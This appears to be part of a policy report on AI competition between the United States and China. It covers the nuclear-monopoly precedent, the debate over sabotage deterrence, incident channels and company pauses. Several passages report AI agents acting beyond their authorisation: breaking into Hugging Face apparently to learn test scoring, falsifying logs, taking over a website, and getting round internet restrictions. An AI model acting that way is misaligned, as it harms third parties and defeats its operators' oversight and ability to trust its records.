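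Leaders may act on a belief in a decisive advantage even if it is false. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) think expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is itself a serious danger to the United States, because it drives an all-out race. They recommend making the country's AI industry more resilient and developing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. If a country could survive a rival's breakthrough, it would have less reason to strike first.

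### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States once had the kind of lead that people now hope for or fear in AI. For four years after August 1945, it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe, and communists took power in Czechoslovakia. In June 1948, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States responded by flying in food and coal and sending B-29 bombers to Britain, but the bombers were not equipped to carry atomic bombs.

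The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had about 50 bombs in 1948, and a trained team needed around two days to assemble one. In May 1949 a committee of American officers led by General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army might meanwhile have overrun western Europe. President Truman also didn't want to start a war that would kill millions of people.

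The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that this history is not reassuring, because the "monopolist interval" that lasted four years for the bomb would be nearly infinite for AGI. Each side would then have a reason to launch an unsafe system before the other could. The four-year nuclear monopoly cannot disprove that claim, but it shows that a new weapon does not bring dominance until its owner has enough of it, knows where to aim it and is willing to use it.

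AI could overcome some of these limits faster. Its owner could copy a finished model immediately, if there were enough chips to run the copies, and could use it for espionage or economic pressure without killing anyone. That would remove much of the moral restraint that Truman felt. But the loser's position has changed even more, because Russia and China can now destroy many American cities, while the Soviet Union could not destroy any in 1948.

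### Threatening sabotage

If a rival's lead in AI might become decisive, a state could try to stop the rival's project before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to do this and call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They think the United States and China are already close to this stand-off, since each can interfere with the other's AI projects.

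The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, but the two threats work differently.

| | Nuclear retaliation | Threatened sabotage of AI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to giving its owner dominance |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
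| What the response destroys | The attacker's cities | The project, and other targets if that fails |
| What each side needs | Weapons that survive a first strike | Knowledge of the rival's projects and a way into them |

A state might first spy on a rival's AI project and secretly sabotage its training runs, then attack its computers openly, then bomb its data centres, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make these steps clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to allow inspections.

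Critics doubt that a state could recognise when to act. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which he thinks would take months to produce superintelligence. The MIRI essay argues that this leaves very little time to respond, and that AI research becomes more automated in small steps, none of which clearly crosses the line. Even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and foreign spies know less. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge.

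A mistaken alarm could start a war. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 foreign projects are dangerous, and that intelligence analysts flag 80 per cent of those but also 10 per cent of the harmless ones. They will flag 80 dangerous projects and 190 harmless ones, so if every flagged project were attacked, about 70 per cent of the attacks would hit harmless projects. Better intelligence would reduce that share, but an attacker who demands more certainty also waits longer.

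Sabotage might not work well enough either. According to the MIRI essay, Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. If an attack broke 11 per cent of the 145,000 chips in this report's example run, the developer could finish in 112 days instead of 100. Developers also save copies of a model as they train it, so they can return to an undamaged version. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* expresses doubt that either country has a credible way to carry out the threat without nuclear weapons. Bigger attacks would delay a project for longer but give the victim a stronger reason to retaliate.

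*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that developers must also keep thieves and terrorists away from their models while remaining open enough for a rival state to watch and sabotage their work. But states normally respond to sabotage by strengthening their defences, which would undermine the arrangement. Nuclear powers had an easier task because they could protect their missiles without making their cities any less vulnerable.

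The argument over whether sabotage is legitimate is partly about which side commits the first coercive act. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, call a threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* answers that pursuing total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage in response is self-defence. That reply is reasonable if the project aims at dominance, but a government that is only funding better commercial models will see an attack on its data centres as aggression.

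*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more ambivalent about deterrence. It argues that deterrence works only if every important decision-maker already believes in it, and that cheaper training will weaken it over time. Deterrence could still delay the most advanced AI and give researchers longer to make it safe. The dangers of sabotage are not enough reason to prefer an unrestrained race, because that also risks escalation.

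The critics have the stronger argument about stability. A saboteur needs to know nearly everything a treaty inspector would, but has to learn it without an inspector's access. The most promising revision is the MIRI essay's proposal to set the limit much earlier, at advanced chipmaking or large concentrations of chips. Satellites and supply records can reveal those, but this limit would also stop harmless work. Threats of sabotage could more plausibly give countries a reason to negotiate such a limit than replace it.

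### A danger to its own maker

The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 destroyed most of the city and had killed perhaps 140,000 people by the end of the year. Nobody could doubt afterwards what the weapon did. But its makers intended that harm for an enemy, so seeing the destruction made the weapon more attractive as well as more frightening.

Some nuclear dangers did reach the countries that built the weapons. In March 1954, an American test in the Pacific, Castle Bravo, released about two and a half times the energy its designers expected. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists later found that American children's teeth contained radioactive strontium from nuclear tests, and public fear of fallout helped bring about the partial test ban of 1963. Fallout is a closer precedent for AI than Hiroshima because each government could protect its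 own citizens by stopping tests.

IST's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026) defines loss of control as a model departing from its authorised limits until its operator can no longer prevent the results. The operator would usually be among the first victims. If leaders believed this, they would have less reason to cheat on an agreement, as the payoffs in the earlier illustration showed. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the usual reason for racing, the belief that superintelligence would be powerful enough to win a war, is also a reason to stop, because anyone who holds that belief should also expect superintelligence to be hard to control and rivals to fight to prevent it.

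A leader can believe that AI endangers both countries and still keep developing it. Experts disagree about the danger, and a government may trust its own engineers to control a model while doubting its rival's. It may also fear the rival's victory more than an accident. The Lowy Institute article calls this a "suicide region", in which both governments know that the technology is unsafe but keep going because each fears the other more. IST expects loss of control to develop gradually before it becomes sudden, so there may be no single event that convinces both governments at once.

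### Did the breach of Hugging Face change minds?

The incident closest to a public demonstration came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. This showed that models could act together in ways their developer had not authorised. But the harm was tiny compared with Hiroshima, and investigators could reconstruct what had happened.

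American public opinion did not clearly shift. In a Fox News poll in January 2026, 59 per cent thought AI was moving too fast, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An Economist/YouGov poll in May found 71 per cent, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Associated Press-NORC poll in October found 64 per cent. The pollsters used different samples and wording, so these figures do not establish a fall, but they do not support the idea that the incident caused a surge of alarm. Most Americans already wanted AI to slow down, and Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) attributed the mood in May mainly to jobs, electricity bills, inequality and the environment.

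Governments' statements changed more, though governments had said some of the same things before the breach. After Xi and Trump met in September, China's government declared that AI must stay under human control. It had used almost the same words in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and in 2021 it had warned that military AI could cause miscalculation and escalation. China and the United States had also agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

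American interest in how models behave is newer. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. He also said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. No written statement included that agreement, and China's Xinhua news agency reported only a general remark by Xi about human control.

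The timing fits the theory that the breach influenced Washington, but other events could have had the same effect. According to War on the Rocks, the United States and China came close to war in the spring over a false intelligence report written by AI, while American forces were fighting Iran. That would worry a government at least as much as an attack on a private company. The two leaders were also preparing for a summit and needed things to agree on.

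Trump's opinion of limits does not seem to have changed. In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", and said it needed watching. He also opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Three days after the meeting, Wang published an essay warning that humanity might lose control of superintelligence. He had given a similar warning with Hendrycks and Schmidt in 2025, so the essay is not evidence that the breach changed his mind.

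## What governments and companies have agreed so far

Trump opposes limits on AI, but in 2026 his government agreed with China to discuss the dangers of AI, and American companies paused some of their own work. Nobody has yet tried a binding, verified limit on frontier models. The table lists the main steps governments and companies have taken instead.

| Agreement or step | What it limits | Who checks | What follows a breach |
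|---|---|---|---|
| US–China talks in Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |
| Commitments by 16 companies in Seoul, May 2024 | Models riskier than a threshold that each company sets | Mostly the company itself | Bad publicity |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons | Nobody | No penalty |
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, from summer 2026 | Some of the company's own training and testing | The company itself | Nothing |
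| Pledges to admit evaluators, September 2026 | Nothing new, but covers existing safety practices | Outsiders working inside the company | The evaluators report it |
| Declaration by 22 leaders, September 2026 | Nothing yet | A UN institution, if states create one | Undecided |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Nothing | Nobody | No penalty for failing to warn |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Nothing, but asks for internal controls | An outside auditor and a committee of the company's board | No legal penalty |
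| Trump–Xi understanding in Shenzhen, November 2026 (American account) | Major military action by AI without a human | Nobody | No penalty announced |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023 the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union promised in the Bletchley Declaration to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI, but they did not agree to any limits. The same month, the United States and China decided to hold formal talks with each other, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

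The US and China met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, while the US wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks.

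The channel lapsed when the American administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to the channel's staffing, which is unrelated to the six features. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks. If frontier training compute kept doubling every six months, it grew about 25-fold in that time.

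In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise would be very hard to verify, because software that launches missiles may look the same from outside as software that advises a general, and neither country would let inspectors near its command system. But the promise costs companies no sales, and neither government seems to think it could win a war by handing the launch decision to a machine. Since both have little reason to cheat, they could do without inspectors, as the United States and Russia did in the Moscow Treaty of 2002.

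The promise is also narrow, because a government could keep it even if its officers did little more than take five minutes to accept or reject a computer's recommendation. They would still formally be in control. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

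### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May. On 20 September, in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that each country warn the other of serious AI incidents. ThePrint reported, citing a source, that the Americans also wanted to raise the distillation of their companies' models. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry describes this round as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

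The leaders endorsed the idea in Washington a few days later. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a separate channel for incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House gave no date for the channel to open and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. By mid-November the governments had still not said who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

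It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as planned. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November. But neither Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) nor the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions a separate meeting of officials or a working channel. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

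The understanding Bessent reported is also vague. In one sentence he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Because nothing is in writing, each government can choose the interpretation that suits it.

Having only two main parties helped. The United States and China agreed on the dialogue and the channel within a week of the New York meeting, without having to persuade anyone else. The belief that AI could give one side a decisive advantage seems to have limited what they agreed to. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that, the day after the summit, Trump said the two countries could build safeguards together but repeated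 that whoever wins in AI wins. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, McGuire says the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

The United States also gave up its best bargaining tool by keeping chips out of the talks. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The rule also covers overseas data centres where Chinese companies had been renting computing power.

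### Why an AI incident is harder to define than a missile launch

The nearest nuclear precedent for the incident channel is a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any accident or unauthorised act that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war, and about unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems. Each also promised advance notice of any planned missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. A launch has a time, a place and a path that the other side's radar can follow, so negotiators could list the events to be reported in a page or two.

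AI has no such list yet, and the experts VOA interviewed differ on what it would include. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The breach of Hugging Face in July would have required a warning under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's. A low threshold could produce so many warnings that officials stop reading them, but raising it could leave a government without a warning until after the harm has occurred.

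Governments also control their missiles, whereas an AI incident usually begins inside a company, which may not know about it. OpenAI says the attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and that it took until 20 July to establish that its own agents were probably responsible. ThePrint reports that other OpenAI agents took over a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for AI agents, and that the public learned of this only months later. But a government whose nuclear command network was attacked might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the attack. Triolo says both countries would first need domestic rules that make AI companies report serious incidents. They would also need technical staff to handle the alerts.

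A warning can also give away more than the sender wants. For example, warning China that an American agent has got into a hospital's network also reveals what the agent can do and which weakness it used. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects such information.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks using AI. But a government could use the channel to call an attack it had ordered a malfunction, and a government reporting a real malfunction might not be believed. The receiving government would need logs from the company to tell the difference, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified their logs.

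A channel limited to a short list of dangerous events would have the best chance of working. AI agents entering nuclear command systems should be first on the list, and Sisson says news of such an incident should quickly reach both leaders. Governments could add other events after using the channel a few times.

### Proposals from other leaders and from experts

On 21 September, twenty-two leaders called for stronger measures in a declaration launched by the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister. They want mandatory testing of frontier models before release, evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain thresholds of ability. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier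 AI models* (2026) notes that the declaration does not create this institution or define the thresholds. It also does not openly call for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

The main obstacle is which countries signed. The leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore did, but The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India among the countries missing at the launch. A limit on frontier training would have had very little effect on most of the signatories, since few of them have a company that could do it. China's absence is a little surprising, because its foreign ministry said a week later that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental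 dialogue*, 2026).

Countries without a weapon have sometimes started a process that countries with it later joined. Ireland, which also signed the AI declaration, began campaigning at the UN in 1958 for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The General Assembly adopted Ireland's resolution in 1961, and the NPT followed in 1968. But by then the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and Russia have no such shared aim in AI, with or without China, and the declaration would apply to the leading countries' own companies as well as to newcomers.

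Shortly before the September summit, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed what the press called "nuclear-style safeguards". They published the proposals as part of a dialogue between American and Chinese experts that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang proposes red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents.

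These ideas come from how nuclear powers dealt with accidents and misunderstandings. The main proposals are rules of conduct and a means of communication, not inspections like the IAEA's. They are easier to accept than inspections because neither country would have to reveal its models, but each would have to trust the other's word. Neither government has officially endorsed them.

### What companies have done

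At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the strictest promise on paper so far. Each company promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them. Companies from both the United States and China thereby accepted a real limit on frontier AI, but each company writes its own thresholds, and nobody can penalise one that changes them.

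Competition has already weakened one such promise, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Companies did pause some work later that year, though, after their own models had caused trouble. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company halted some of its training for two weeks in August and held its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got round its internet restrictions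 during training. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of its next model.

These pauses support the idea that a developer will hold back when it believes a model endangers the developer itself. They also seem to have cost little, since Anthropic and OpenAI both increased their revenue in the quarter that included the August pauses by continuing to sell existing models. But each pause was short, covered one company and ended when that company chose, so none is evidence that a company would stay stopped while a rival overtook it. Competitors who agreed to slow down might also break American antitrust law unless the government authorised the agreement, a problem that the nuclear powers' weapons laboratories never had.

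The pledge to admit evaluators could do more for a future treaty. According to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, Dario Amodei proposed in September that AI companies give independent evaluators the access of an employee to check safety practices and report misbehaviour by models. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. An evaluator inside a company can see things that no satellite or power meter would show. The evaluators would be a little like the resident inspectors at Soviet and American missile factories, except that those inspectors came from the rival country. Beijing would have little reason to believe an American evaluator's report on an American company. But like licensing and facility audits, the evaluators could give Washington a better view of its own industry.

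On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Nvidia and the five leading American AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI). No Chinese company is part of it. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit. All the leading American developers could be brought into one agreement because there are so few of them. The accord was also easy to sign because it does not cap what anyone may build.

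### Hotlines first, limits later?

Supporters of these first steps point to the Cold War. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Washington and Moscow learned how slowly their messages reached each other. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline, and less than two months later they signed the partial test ban. The 1971 agreement on accidents followed, and in 1972 they signed the first limits on missile forces and an agreement to prevent incidents at sea.

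War on the Rocks makes the best case that AI is at the same stage. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals' behaviour easier to read, so governments can take them before they trust each other enough to agree to limits. The United States used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep Moscow from misjudging its actions. In 1987 the two countries added permanent Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which later took on cyber incidents too. President Obama used the hotline in 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. A permanent office with its own staff might also have saved the Geneva channel.

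A scholar at Tsinghua quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and prefers narrow cooperation where interests overlap, such as comparing safety tests or practising together for an AI emergency.

Others suspect that talking has become a substitute for restraint. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, says the 2026 summits achieved Xi's aim of "dragging things out". Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the superintelligence race, welcomed world leaders' calls at the UN but said the situation urgently needs practical solutions (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). War on the Rocks concedes that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. The measures are also easy to abandon, as Russia showed in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its forces under a European agreement.

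The nuclear sequence is inconclusive. The hotline may not have led to the later limits on arsenals, since the fear left by the Cuban crisis could explain both. The first limits also came nine years after the hotline, and the Soviet stockpile roughly tripled in that time. AI would change far more in nine years than nuclear weapons did. Even at the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress, about seven H100s could do the work of the example run by then.

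A better test is whether a step builds something that a limit would also need. Unlike a telephone line, a serious incident channel would do this, because both governments would have to agree on what an incident is and make their companies report what their models do. Before the September talks, Triolo expected the two sides to try to define a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. No limit could work without that definition. Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models would also help. If the channel opens without reporting rules, the sceptics will probably be right.

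Slow progress on AI is only weak evidence that it is harder to limit than nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen, on the day they discussed AI, Trump and Xi joined Putin in declaring that a nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but no new limits. Politics can therefore block an agreement even when inspectors know how to check compliance, as they do with missiles. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered the other a detailed plan for AI inspections, so nobody knows whether they would reject one.
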